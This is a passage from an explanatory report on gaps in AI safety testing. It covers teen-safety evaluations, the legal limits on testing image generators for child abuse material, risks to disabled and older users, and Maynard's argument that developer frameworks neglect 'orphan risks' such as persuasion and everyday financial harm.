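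A similar study of farming could follow farmers through a season and compare the harvests of those with and without a chatbot. For welfare services, researchers could count how many eligible people receive a benefit after asking a model for help. Both studies would take months, so no developer could repeat them for each release, but even one would help readers judge whether the quick tests predict these outcomes.

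### Children, disabled people and older people

OpenAI published its first dedicated tests for users under 18 in August 2026. The tests of GPT-6 Astra covered six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. GPT-6 Luna did better than its predecessor in five areas and worse on self-harm, though that decline was small enough that it could be due to chance.

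OpenAI ran Astra's tests with the protections for teenagers switched on, so the scores don't apply to teenagers the system mistakes for adults. Suppose the system recognises 80% of teenagers, and on hard cases the model gives a bad answer 2% of the time with the protections and 10% without them. The real rate for teenagers is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%, nearly twice the published 2%. A reader also needs to know how often the system gets a user's age wrong.

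The protections may also apply to only one product. Anthropic addressed some child-safety weaknesses in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 largely through instructions in its own Claude app, so a homework tool that another company builds on either model may lack those instructions.

People use image generators to make sexual images of children. The main American reporting centre received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material connected with child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025. In a 2026 audit of 14 image and video generators, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated child safety sections in their documentation. OpenAI has since listed cards for a newer image generator and for a classifier that detects abuse images.

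Part of the reason for the silence is legal. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that in the United States it is illegal to generate such images even to test a safeguard, and developers generally can't possess existing ones. Developers therefore either test harmless substitutes or don't test at all. Removing illegal images from the training data isn't enough to prevent a model from producing them, because it can combine two harmless ideas. Kale and colleagues showed this by training a model on pictures of blond people and separate pictures of people with glasses. The model could then produce blond people with glasses, though the training data contained no such pictures.

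They want lawmakers to let vetted institutions run secure tests. Meanwhile, without breaking the law or publishing anything dangerous, a developer can report which substitutes it used, how often its filters failed on them, and whether it works with a reporting hotline.

**Disabled people** may depend on a model for something they can't easily check. If a blind person photographs a medicine box and the model misreads the dose, that mistake would be one error among thousands in a general test of image recognition. Dyslexia may make a person's writing seem less educated to a model, which could trigger the differences that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found, though they didn't test this. **Older people** may have similar problems with small print or unfamiliar menus, and fraudsters often target them. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 lists user wellbeing, child safety and bias as areas of testing.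 A reader would have to check the details of those tests to see whether any of the test users were old or disabled.

### Orphan risks

Developers put more effort into the risk of biological weapons than into bad advice about benefits because their safety frameworks are mainly about catastrophes. Maynard argues in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human) that this focus leaves "orphan risks", which matter to society but get little formal attention from the companies. He compared safety and compliance documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and identified four things that make a company more likely to list a risk: it is easy to measure, it is severe, it is easy to audit, and the company can address it cheaply without falling behind competitors.

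Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, treated it as seriously as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion because the new version covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". The company would handle persuasion through its usage policies. In May 2026, much the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a document that OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law. Maynard sees little sign that the danger had suddenly grown, and concludes that regulators had begun to influence OpenAI's list of risks.

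Everyday harm to poorer users would rarely meet OpenAI's severity test, whose threshold for financial damage is at least $100 billion. If wrong advice cost 10 million families $200 each, many of them could lose what they spend on food in a month, but the total would be only $2 billion.

Developers still have strong reasons to concentrate on catastrophes. Skilled testers are scarce, a pandemic can't be undone, and no court or consumer agency could compensate its victims. Everyday mistakes show up in complaints and usage data, so a company can correct them after release. A framework that covered every harm might also become too long to enforce.

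That argument justifies giving catastrophic risks the strictest rules and the best testers. It is less convincing as a reason to leave results by user group out of system cards, because the two kinds of testing hardly compete for resources. Testing whether a model could help build a weapon takes biologists, secrecy and months of work, while running old science questions with five different user descriptions takes some computing time.

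OpenAI tests health advice and teenage safety outside its framework, so what Maynard calls an orphan risk can still get some attention, but it has no published limit. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the previous model on simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway, explaining that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI had set no public threshold for self-harm that would have required it to wait.
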